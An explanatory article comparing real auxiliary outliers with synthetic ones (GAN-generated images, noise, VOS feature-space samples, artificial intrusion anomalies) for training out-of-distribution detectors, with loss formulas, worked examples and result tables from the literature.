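# Can Synthetic Outliers Replace Real Auxiliary Data in Novelty Detection?

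## How a novelty detector is trained with outliers

Novelty detection, which most researchers call out-of-distribution detection, means recognizing inputs unlike anything in a machine-learning model's training data, so that the model can decline to answer instead of guessing. In-distribution (ID) inputs are of the kinds the model learned to handle. Any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD), or novel, such as a moose in front of a driving system that learned only cars and stop signs. One common way to build a detector is to show the model examples of "unknown" inputs, called outliers, while it learns its ordinary task. Researchers can take these outliers from real datasets or manufacture them. Real outliers take work to collect and clean, so it matters in practice whether manufactured ones work as well, and experiments have given conflicting answers.

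### Why a classifier can be confident about the unknown

A classifier turns each input $x$ into one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The formula divides the whole probability among the known classes, whatever the input, and leaves no share for "none of these". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier that meets an airplane. If the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence, because nothing in its training rewarded features that separate animals from aircraft. They also tested a novel class more similar to a known one. They trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks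 in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, and used dogs as the novel inputs. Cats and dogs overlapped heavily in the network's internal representation, and a detector based on distances in that representation did barely better than chance.

Confidence can also grow with distance from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Under a very mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor drives the probability of some class toward 1. Far enough out, the network reduces to a single linear formula, so the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the factor, and softmax turns large gaps into near certainty. The theorem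 does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have limits, but a milder version of the problem appears in measurements on real images. The paper's ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average top probability of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, and 0.764 on CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 other classes.

Confidence falls on unfamiliar images, and the simplest detectors use that drop. A detector needs a novelty score, which should be high for novel inputs, and a threshold. The simplest score is the negative of the top softmax probability. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe the general arrangement in terms of confidence, as selective classification, in which the model gives its prediction if the confidence score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. Developers can set the threshold without any novel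 data, typically so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs and wrongly rejects the other 5%.

Any score of this type still has a weakness, because a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog also gets a low top probability, even though both classes are familiar. Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution, and a classifier's probabilities measure only the first.

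### The outlier exposure loss

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a model to be unconfident on outliers while it learns its normal task. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced it, and Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, still start from the same recipe. For a classifier, training minimizes

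$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[H(U, p(x'))\big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on familiar inputs, which is small when the correct class $y$ gets a high probability. The second term averages over the outliers. $H(U, p)$ is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the model's output:

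$$H(U, p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

The loss on outliers reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes get the same probability. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, values they chose so that classification accuracy hardly changed. In most of their image experiments, they trained a finished classifier for ten more passes with this objective.

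An example from *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the loss works. A classifier has the classes cat, dog and truck, and the outlier is a school bus. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| School bus | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probabilities | OE loss | Energy (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training with outliers | 0, 1, 5 | 0.007, 0.018, 0.976 | 3.02 | −5.02 |
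| After | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.27, 0.33, 0.40 | 1.11 | −2.11 |

The model initially labels the bus a truck with 98% confidence, and the loss is 3.02. The loss later falls to 1.11, close to the minimum of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the bus's contribution to the objective falls from 1.51 to 0.56. A real truck with the logits 0, 1 and 5 would have a classification loss of only 0.02. So the two terms conflict as long as the network represents trucks and buses alike, and training can lower both only by finding features that distinguish trucks from buses. The hope is that these features also help detect novel inputs that nobody collected.

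Some papers, including *AOE*, write the second term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Because the target is always the uniform distribution, this divergence differs from the cross-entropy only by the constant $\log K$, so training is the same.

Wan and colleagues object to the uniform target because it discards how much an input resembles each class. A school bus, for example, looks more like a truck than a cat. They replace the uniform target with a softened copy of the model's own prediction, made by dividing the logits by a learned temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 5, the bus in the table would have the target 0.20, 0.25, 0.55. The change improved detection on all three of their image benchmarks, so the uniform target is probably more convenient than optimal. Li and colleagues object more fundamentally that outlier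 exposure still uses label uncertainty as a proxy for novelty, and that adding outliers does not remove the mismatch. This describes the loss fairly, but how much harm the mismatch does depends on how well the trained response generalizes from the outliers to other novel inputs, which only experiments can show.

### The energy score and its loss

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so any information in the overall level of the logits is lost. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it, the energy:

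$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Large logits give an input a low energy, which marks it as familiar, while a high energy marks it as novel. In one case, a CIFAR-10 classifier's top probabilities for a CIFAR-10 image and a house-number image were nearly identical, at 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

In the school-bus table the energy rises along with the fall in the OE loss, but the loss does not guarantee this. Logits of 5, 5 and 5 would bring the OE loss to its minimum and give an energy of −6.10, which looks even more familiar than the confident mistake did. A detector that relies on energy therefore benefits from a loss that acts on energy directly. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, use a logistic loss, the standard loss for separating two groups:

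$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\log(1 + e^{-\phi(E(x'))})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\log(1 + e^{\phi(E(x))})\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is a small network that learns to rescale the energy. The objective is the classification loss plus $L$ times a weight. If $\phi$ leaves the energy unchanged, the school bus has a loss of 5.03 before training and still 2.23 at the logits in the table's second row. Its loss drops below 0.69 only once its energy rises above zero. A truck with energy −5.02 has a loss below 0.01.

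Liu and colleagues had used a different loss for the same purpose. It applies a squared penalty to familiar inputs with energy above one limit and to outliers with energy below another. The logistic version does not require tuning these two limits.

### Three sources of outliers

Auxiliary outliers are real examples from outside the training classes, such as photographs from the web. For text, *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the web corpus C4 as an example. Feature-space outliers exist only as vectors in the model's internal representation. Du and colleagues, for instance, sample them from the low-probability edge of each class. Generated outliers are complete images or texts from a generative model. Feature-space and generated outliers are both synthetic, meaning that they are manufactured to take the place of auxiliary ones.

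### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers recur in nearly every comparison of detectors. Suppose a detector gives ten inputs these novelty scores:

- Familiar inputs: 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60
- Novel inputs: 0.25, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random novel input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The five novel and five familiar inputs form 25 pairs. The novel input at 0.25 scores higher than three of the familiar inputs, and the other four novel inputs score higher than all five, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 92%. Random scoring would give 50% on average.

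FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the error rate on one group of inputs at the single threshold where the detector correctly handles 95% of the other group. Lower is better. Papers differ on which group they hold at 95%. Hendrycks and colleagues treat novel inputs as the positives. They fix the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of novel inputs, and count false alarms on familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, also treats novel inputs as the positives. Liu and colleagues, like many later papers, fix the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and count the novel inputs it wrongly accepts.

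The choice of which group to hold at 95% changes the FPR95, even with the same detector and scores. With five inputs in each group, reaching 95% means getting all five right. To catch all five novel inputs, the threshold must drop to 0.25, so the familiar inputs at 0.30 and 0.60 raise false alarms and the FPR95 is 40%. To accept all five familiar inputs, the threshold must be above 0.60, so only the novel input at 0.25 is wrongly accepted and the FPR95 is 20%. FPR95 figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both hold the same group at 95%, whereas AUROC is the same whichever group is chosen. Fixing the familiar group is closer to how developers set thresholds in practice, because the data they have are familiar.

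### Near and far novelty

Novel data is called near if it closely resembles the training data and far if it plainly differs. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as near. Both contain small color photographs of specific objects, and some of their classes are similar, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. They count images of digits, whether handwritten (MNIST) or on house fronts (SVHN), as far, since these differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level image statistics. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same groups. Both works also clean the test sets, for example by removing from Tiny ImageNet, another near set, 1,203 images that overlap with CIFAR.

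These labels rest on human judgment about content, and they do not always match measured distances. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured distances between datasets with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, and sorted the datasets into near, mid and far. Relative to CIFAR-10, the house numbers were classed as mid. The results from Hein and colleagues are another reason for caution about the labels, because their classifier was more confident on the house numbers, labeled far, than on CIFAR-100, labeled near.

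For ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clear division by meaning and instead grouped the test sets by how hard they were for detectors. Near novelty is therefore harder on that benchmark partly because of how the groups were defined.

### Keeping training outliers apart from test novelties

The outliers used in training must share no classes with the novel inputs in the test. If pickup trucks appear in both, the model has been trained directly on how to respond to them, and a good score on them is an ordinary classification result. It gives no evidence about inputs that nobody anticipated, which a novelty detector is meant to catch. Zhang and colleagues report that the first version of their benchmark contained such an overlap, which turned detection into "a trivial supervised classification problem". They now require separate classes, including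 for the outliers that researchers use for tuning.

Papers differ in how strictly they separate the two sets. Hendrycks and colleagues took their training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge web collection, and removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR. This is weaker than removing whole classes, because other photographs of pickup trucks could remain. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a stricter benchmark, with training outliers from a different group of datasets than the one under test. It describes the original method as permitting partial overlap, but that is hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper, which specifies disjoint sets.

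The rule also applies to synthetic outliers. Training on generated images of pickup trucks breaks it just as training on photographs of them does.

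## The case for real auxiliary data

The argument for real outliers dates from 2018, when Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outlier exposure. They argued that "real and diverse data is enough", whereas researchers, they said, had assumed that a detector needed synthetic outliers or real ones chosen to lie close to the training data. They believed that a model trained on diverse outliers learns heuristics that also help it detect kinds of novelty missing from the outlier set.

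### What real outliers achieved in the original experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers from large general collections. They used pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images for classifiers of small images, pictures from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, for classifiers of larger images, and sentences from Wikipedia for text classifiers. The table gives the FPR95, counted as false alarms on familiar images and averaged over eight or nine sets of novel images.

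| Familiar data | No outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Text classifiers improved too. The false alarm rate of a classifier of newsgroup posts fell from 42.4% to 4.9%, with the threshold set to catch 90% of novel texts.

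The house-number classifier most directly supports the idea that the cues carry over. Its outliers were ordinary photographs, yet its false alarms when detecting emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. Real outliers also helped PixelCNN++, which estimates how probable an image is rather than classifying it. Before training with outliers, it assigned higher probabilities to house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images it had been trained on, and its AUROC on house numbers was 15.8%, far worse than chance. Training with outliers raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

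These averages include some failures on near novelty. When a CIFAR-100 classifier had to detect CIFAR-10 images, real outliers reduced the FPR95 only from 64.9% to 62.1%, and the AUROC barely changed. Outliers did not help a scene classifier detect 69 kinds of scene it had never learned (87.5% with them, 87.3% without). Outliers helped more in other near cases. A CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 43.5% to 28.0%, and a Tiny ImageNet classifier's FPR95 on other ImageNet classes fell from 67.3% to 11.6%. The outliers in the Tiny ImageNet test came from the same wider collection as both the familiar and the novel images, which may have made the task easier. The 2018 results therefore support a strong claim about varied novelty on average, but a much weaker one about novelty that closely resembles the training data.

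### The comparison with GAN-made outliers

The same paper compared real outliers with synthetic ones made by a method that Kimin Lee and colleagues had published in 2018. The method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained to fool a second network, to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. Lee and colleagues had reported that for CIFAR classifiers a GAN could be a better source of outliers than a real dataset such as the house numbers.

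Hendrycks and colleagues used that method's public code to train a 40-4 Wide ResNet, an image classifier with 40 layers, each four times the standard width. They trained one version without outliers and another together with the GAN, then trained the second version further on real outliers.

| Familiar data | Measure | No outliers | GAN | GAN, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
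| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

The GAN images raised the AUROC slightly on both datasets, but far less than the real outliers did. On CIFAR-10, the GAN images also made the detector worse at the strict threshold.

Lee and colleagues had trained and tuned a separate network for each set of novel images, using samples from that set. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the code's default settings and tested one model on every set. This is the fairer test of a detector for unknown inputs, but it also means that the GAN results here come from a method nobody adjusted to the new conditions.

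The table also has no column for real outliers alone, because the last model was trained on both GAN and real outliers. It therefore shows only that adding real outliers to GAN outliers helps a great deal. The closest comparison is the main experiment, in which a narrower network (40-2) that used only real outliers as auxiliary data reached an FPR95 of 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% on CIFAR-100, both better than the combined model's results. Because the networks differ, this cannot prove that the GAN stage contributed nothing, but the real images very probably account for most of the combined model's improvement.

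The age of the generator is a more serious limit. Hendrycks and colleagues left Tiny ImageNet, Places365 and all the text tasks out of the comparison because GANs of that type could not reliably generate such images or text. The result is therefore good evidence against one 2018 generator on small images, but weak evidence about later generators, which can produce detailed pictures of almost anything.

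### Noise that the classifier memorized

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried synthetic outliers that are easier to make, by adding noise to images. The classifier quickly memorized the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new kinds of novelty no better than before. They give no figures for this attempt, but the explanation is plausible. Any feature that separates the outliers from the normal data lowers the outlier loss, so if all the outliers are grainy, the network can learn to detect grain without learning anything about content.

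A later experiment on video had a similar result. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Harry Potter?*, trained a human action classifier on UCF101, a standard collection of short clips, and used Gaussian noise as one of several outlier sets. Average AUROC over four sets of novel videos was 66.4% with the noise and 66.5% with no outliers.

### Realism, diversity and size

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, real datasets have three useful properties: realism, diversity and size. A large web collection has all three, so its success alone cannot show which of them matters.

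The evidence on size is the clearest. Most of the experiments used only around 1% of the 80 million images, and cutting the outlier set to 50,000 images made a negligible difference. Because the collection is so varied, this cut left diversity largely intact. The finding applies only above 50,000 images. In *AP-OOD*'s text experiments, detection kept improving as the number of web passages rose from zero to 10,000, so an outlier set can be too small.

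To test the effect of outlier diversity, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes. They measured detection with AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes what fraction of flagged inputs are novel as the threshold varies. Their tests had one novel image for every five familiar ones, so random scoring would give an AUPR of about 17%.

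| Outlier classes | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| 10 | 78.5% |
| 30 | 85.1% |
| 50 | 85.3% |

Adding classes beyond 30 barely helped. The gain from 10 to 30 classes looks like an effect of diversity, but the paper does not report whether the number of images was held constant. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so if all of them were used, the outlier set also tripled from 5,000 to 15,000 images.

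Another of their results makes size a less likely explanation. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved with CIFAR-10 as its outlier set, even though CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and that many images from the web collection had been enough. CIFAR-10 lacks variety, with only ten classes, but it also closely resembles CIFAR-100, so this comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of similarity.

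Sun and colleagues did hold the number constant. They collected 7,818 clips of "atypical" video and trained with four categories: science fiction, animation, accidents, and abnormal events such as crimes. The table averages their AUROC figures over the four test sets. Where they used only some of the categories, it also averages over every possible combination.

| Outliers for the video classifier | Average AUROC |
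|---|---|
| None | 66.5% |
| Diving videos only | 64.9% |
| Kinetics-400 (varied everyday actions) | 72.6% |
| Atypical video, one category | 68.6% |
| Atypical video, two categories | 71.3% |
| Atypical video, three categories | 72.8% |
| Atypical video, all four categories | 75.0% |

This is better evidence for diversity than anything in the 2018 paper, because the steady rise cannot come from extra clips. Results also became less dependent on which categories were included, though this is partly automatic, since any two sets of three categories out of four share at least two. The comparison between atypical video and Kinetics-400 is harder to interpret because two of the four test sets, of computer-rendered people and stage performances, come from the same atypical collection as the outliers. Atypical video's advantage averages 2.8 points on those two sets and 2.0 points on the other two.

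A diverse outlier set did not give the best result on every test. With animation as the only outlier category, the AUROC on stage performances was 89.7%, compared with 74.6% for all four categories together. But animation did much worse on the other test sets, and a developer who doesn't know what kind of novel data to expect can't pick the best category in advance. The argument for a diverse set is that it avoids the worst choices, such as using only abnormal events as outliers, which gave an AUROC of 53.7% on stage performances, lower than with no outliers.

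That leaves realism, which none of these experiments isolates. GAN images differ from photographs in realism but probably also in variety, because the GAN learned from the CIFAR images alone. Noise-distorted images also differ in both ways. The video results count somewhat against realism, since the entirely real diving clips made detection worse and unrealistic animation helped. But the diving result could also be due to contamination, where familiar examples are mislabeled as outliers. UCF101 itself includes diving, so some of the clips probably showed familiar actions. Sun and colleagues had removed cliff diving from Kinetics-400 for this reason.

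Diversity can also make synthetic outliers more useful. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) describes a detector that learns from generated objects inserted into street photographs. The detector performed worse when the range of inserted objects shrank, which the paper attributes to lost diversity. As with real outliers, quantity mattered less, and a quarter of the inserted objects gave most of the benefit. Twenty of the 90 object types also occur in the test sets, which breaches the separation rule, but the paper argues that losing these types does not explain the drop. If that is right, synthetic outliers can also provide the diversity that is the best-supported part of the case for real data.

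### Whether outliers should be difficult

Generators like the 2018 GAN are designed to produce outliers near the decision boundary, on the theory that a detector learns the most from these. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a version of this idea with real data, using online hard example mining, which gives more weight during training to the examples the model currently handles worst. Detection improved on the hardest novel inputs but got slightly worse on inputs such as noise, which lack the local structure of ordinary images. They concluded that a detector does not necessarily learn everything it needs from difficult outliers.

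In their text experiments, however, processing the outlier text to look more like the training text improved detection significantly, because otherwise the network could tell the two apart by superficial cues. The two findings are compatible. Outliers should be hard to recognize by format alone, but a set of only borderline cases leaves out the easy novelties, which a detector must also catch.

*DOS* (2023) similarly argues against sampling at random from a large real collection, because the model learns nothing from many of the outliers picked this way. Earlier methods picked the outliers that the classifier was most confident about, and they did better than methods with no auxiliary data. But choosing on that basis alone can favor a few classes and miss much of the collection, so *DOS* proposes sampling for diversity.

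### Who still relies on real outliers, and why

Sun and colleagues prefer collected data because videos or features from generative models may lack diversity and may differ from real data. Their experiments show that varied collected video works, but they did not test this concern about generated data, since none of their outlier sets came from a generative model.

Shen and colleagues use real outliers as a stand-in for the full range of novel inputs in the open world, which is unavailable during training. Their method learns one set of directions that describes familiar images and another that describes the outliers, then compares how well each set reconstructs a new image. They acknowledge that they have no guarantee for unseen kinds of novelty, and that how the outliers' coverage affects detection errors still needs analysis. They also tried a less varied outlier set, with 100 ImageNet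 classes as familiar data and 800 others as outliers. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, their method improved FPR95 from 69.2% to 63.6% but lowered AUROC from 85.8% to 80.8%. They take this as a sign that their method does not depend solely on a very diverse collection, though the mixed result is weak support for that claim.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant diseases, also trains with real outliers. One of its methods goes further than outlier exposure by adding an explicit "unknown" class to the classifier. The paper treats this method as roughly an upper bound on what is possible when developers already know and have labeled the novelty, an assumption it calls demanding. Hendrycks and colleagues had also tried such a class, but found it less competitive than training the ordinary outputs toward uniformity.

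*Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes varied outliers as hard to handle in the model's internal representation. Its method pushes them into directions that familiar images hardly use, without requiring the outliers to resemble one another. On CIFAR-100, this gave an FPR95 of 29.6%, about 8 points better than ordinary outlier exposure.

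Some researchers who use real data doubt that it should come from a separate dataset. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that a model trained with outliers from a different dataset may learn the differences between datasets, such as image style, and then fail on unknown classes. It favors pools of unlabeled images from both familiar and novel classes, where an algorithm must first pick out the familiar ones.

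Li and colleagues tested how far the benefit of real outliers extends, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a subset of ImageNet classes as outliers. Detection improved on most test sets of new classes, but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They think this is probably because the digits differ so much from natural photographs. This failure on far novelty limits the claim that the cues carry over, since the clearest failures in 2018 were on near novelty. They also found that the model's accuracy on familiar classes whose appearance had changed was more than 10% lower than after standard training.

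*AP-OOD* argues that the choice of real outliers is crucial because it shapes the boundary between familiar and novel data, and outliers that differ from the novelty met in use can put that boundary in the wrong place. Its method can train with or without outliers. Without them, it reduced the average FPR95 on a news-summarization task to 4.7%, from 27.8% for the best earlier method. The paper explains that this flexibility helps when outliers are scarce. Engineers can record a healthy machine for as long as they like, but defects are rare, so a large and varied set of recordings from defective machines may be impossible to obtain.

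## The case for synthetic outliers

Where real outliers are scarce, as with defective machines, developers can generate synthetic ones from the training data. Supporters believe synthetic outliers can replace collected ones in other fields too. They argue that samples just outside the training data do the most to shape a detector's boundary, and that a program can produce such samples for any task. Developers then don't have to find a second dataset or remove the familiar classes from it.

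### Artificial anomalies before deep learning

The idea dates back at least to 2001, when Fan, Miller and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Anomalies to Detect Unknown and Known Network Intrusions*, tried to detect new kinds of attack on computer networks. A program that only learns rules to separate the classes in its training data has nothing to separate if all the data is normal connections, so they added invented connections labeled "anomaly". They did not know where the true boundary around the normal data was, so they assumed it might be very close to the known data and made "near misses" by copying a real record and changing one feature.

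Their algorithm makes more near misses for rare values. Suppose that 900 connections use the web, 90 use file transfer and 10 use remote login. For remote login, the algorithm picks 900 − 10 = 890 records at random and changes the service in each to something other than remote login. For file transfer, it does the same with 810 records. The learner then has to form specific rules for the rare services instead of covering them with a broad rule for the majority.

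Trained only on normal connections and near misses, the detector caught 94.26% of the intrusions in a simulated military network, and 2.02% of its alarms were false. But nearly all of these intrusions were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic. The detector caught only 1.3% of probes, which scan a network for weak points.

A near miss can also be a normal connection. To filter out such cases, Fan and colleagues proposed training a model on the real and artificial records together, then deleting any artificial anomaly that the model classifies as a known type. They repeat this until the set stops changing much.

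Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, review many methods of this kind. Most train a classifier to separate real records from artificial ones, which has a basis in probability theory. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the normal data, $q(x)$ the density of the artificial outliers, and $n$ and $m$ the numbers of each. The best possible classifier gives $x$ this probability of being real:

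$$c(x) = \frac{n\,p(x)}{n\,p(x) + m\,q(x)}$$

If the developer knows $q$, they can use the classifier's output to calculate $p(x)$, which is how common inputs like $x$ are in the normal data. The formula also shows that the classifier's decisions depend on the number of outliers. With equal numbers of outliers and normal examples, the classifier labels $x$ an outlier when $p(x) < q(x)$, but with twice as many outliers as normal examples, it does so when $p(x) < 2q(x)$. Steinbuss and Böhm find it surprising that many inventors of these methods do not discuss how many outliers to generate. In their experiments, the quality of a method also varied widely from one dataset to another.

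### Why samples near the boundary might matter most

The GAN method from the previous section comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, which also makes the argument for boundary samples in neural networks. Novel inputs vary too widely for any training set to include every kind, so the paper proposes sampling close to the training data. In its two-dimensional example, a small network learned to separate two clusters of points inside a square running from −50 to 50 in each direction, and to have low confidence on 100 outliers. When the outliers were spread over the whole square, the network remained overconfident in areas near the clusters. When they came from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, it had low confidence everywhere in the large square except on the clusters, even in areas where there had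 been no outliers.

Geometry explains part of this. The large square has 6.25 times the area of the small one, so covering it equally densely would take 625 outliers. In ten dimensions the ratio would be $2.5^{10}$, or about 9,500, and even a small image has thousands of dimensions. Sampling near the data therefore requires far fewer outliers, provided that low confidence learned there also extends outward.

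Lee and colleagues offer this second step only as an intuition, that the effect of the boundary "might propagate" to the rest of the space. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) repeats it without the "might". The intuition held inside the square, but Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become confident again far enough from the data in almost every direction, so for these networks it cannot hold at every distance from the data.

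Lee and colleagues also took an image experiment as evidence for choosing outliers close to the training data. For a house-number classifier, real photographs were more useful outliers than random noise. But the photographs showed rooms and buildings, which do not look much like house numbers, and they differed from noise in realism and variety as well as closeness, so the result fits the case for real data just as well.

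### The GAN method

The GAN method takes labeled training images and random vectors and produces new images, along with a classifier trained on them. In an ordinary GAN, the generator learns to fool a second network, the discriminator, so its images come to resemble the training data.

Lee and colleagues make the classifier a third participant and penalize the generator whenever the classifier is confident about a generated image. The generator minimizes

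$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(G(z)))\big]$$

Here $G(z)$ is the image made from the random vector $z$, $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real, and $p$ is the classifier's output. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution $U$ and that output. A typical picture of a cat does well on the first term because it could pass for a training image, but badly on the second because the classifier recognizes it. Meaningless noise that leaves the classifier unsure does badly on the first term and well on the second. The best compromise is an image at the edge of the training data. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) explains that the weight $\beta$ controls how close to the edge the images are.

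Training repeats three updates:

1. The discriminator learns to separate the current generated images from real ones.
2. The generator changes its images to lower the loss above.
3. The classifier learns the correct labels for real images and uniform outputs for generated ones.

Lee and colleagues state that this procedure is guaranteed to converge because every step lowers the objective. This is doubtful because the discriminator's update raises part of the objective, which the generator's update then lowers.

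On two clusters of points, an ordinary GAN produced samples in the dense centers, while the modified GAN produced them around the edges. On handwritten digits the separation was less clean, and some generated images still looked like digits. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports that even after a lot of tuning, the samples were close to the training data but did not follow its whole boundary. This is unsurprising, because a generator can achieve a low loss by producing images along only one part of the boundary. The method can also be unstable. For CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues report an FPR95 of 83.7% with another network design, far worse than the 37.3% given earlier.

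### VOS: low-probability draws from a Gaussian

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) generates new vectors rather than images. It produces them from the vectors that a classifier computes just before its last layer, together with their class labels. The classifier's vectors have far fewer dimensions than the images and already reflect the classes.

Du and colleagues designed it mainly for object detectors, which find and label every object in a photograph. Collected photographs are awkward outliers for this task because one picture can contain both a familiar car and an unfamiliar moose. VOS works with a separate vector for each object, so it can make an outlier without making a scene around it. The procedure is as follows:

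1. Train the network normally for the first two-thirds of the training run, so that the classes form distinct clusters.
2. Store recent vectors from each class, up to 1,000 in the main experiments. Compute the mean $\hat\mu_k$ of each class $k$ and one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ for all the classes, which describes how widely vectors scatter around their class mean in each direction.
3. Draw 10,000 random vectors per class from the Gaussian distribution with this mean and covariance.
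4. Keep the draw with the lowest density in each class and discard the others.
5. Pass the remaining vectors through the last layer to obtain logits, and train the network to give them high energy.

In general form, the outliers for class $k$ are the draws with a density below a small threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{V}_k = \left\{ v \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\mu_k, \hat\Sigma) \;:\; \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{m/2}|\hat\Sigma|^{1/2}} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 (v-\hat\mu_k)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}(v-\hat\mu_k)\right) < \epsilon \right\}$$

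Here $m$ is the number of dimensions. Step 4 sets $\epsilon$ implicitly, because only the least likely draw remains.

For a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, suppose a class has mean (2, 1), variance 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and no correlation between the two directions. The factor in front of the exponential is then $1/(4\pi) \approx 0.080$. Let $\epsilon$ be 0.001.

| Draw | Straight-line distance from the mean | Exponent | Density | Result |
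|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | 4.1 | −½(4²/4 + 1²/1) = −2.5 | 0.0065 | Rejected |
| (3, 4.5) | 3.6 | −½(1²/4 + 3.5²/1) = −6.25 | 0.00015 | Accepted |

VOS accepts the second draw even though it is closer to the mean, because the class varies little vertically and a vertical deviation of 3.5 is very unusual. About one draw in 80 would pass this threshold. The actual procedure keeps one in 10,000, and in two dimensions that draw would typically be more than four standard deviations from the mean.

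VOS tests each sampled vector only against the class it was drawn from. A vector that is very unlikely for the cat class could still lie among the dog features, and VOS would accept it as an outlier.

Du and colleagues also compared VOS with other sources of synthetic outliers. The familiar data was PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes of everyday objects, and the novel objects came from COCO, a larger collection of photographs.

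| Outliers for the object detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.7% |
| Blends of two familiar objects | 61.2–64.0% |
| Familiar vectors with added noise | 68.0% |
| GAN images | 83.7% |
| Pure Gaussian noise | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |

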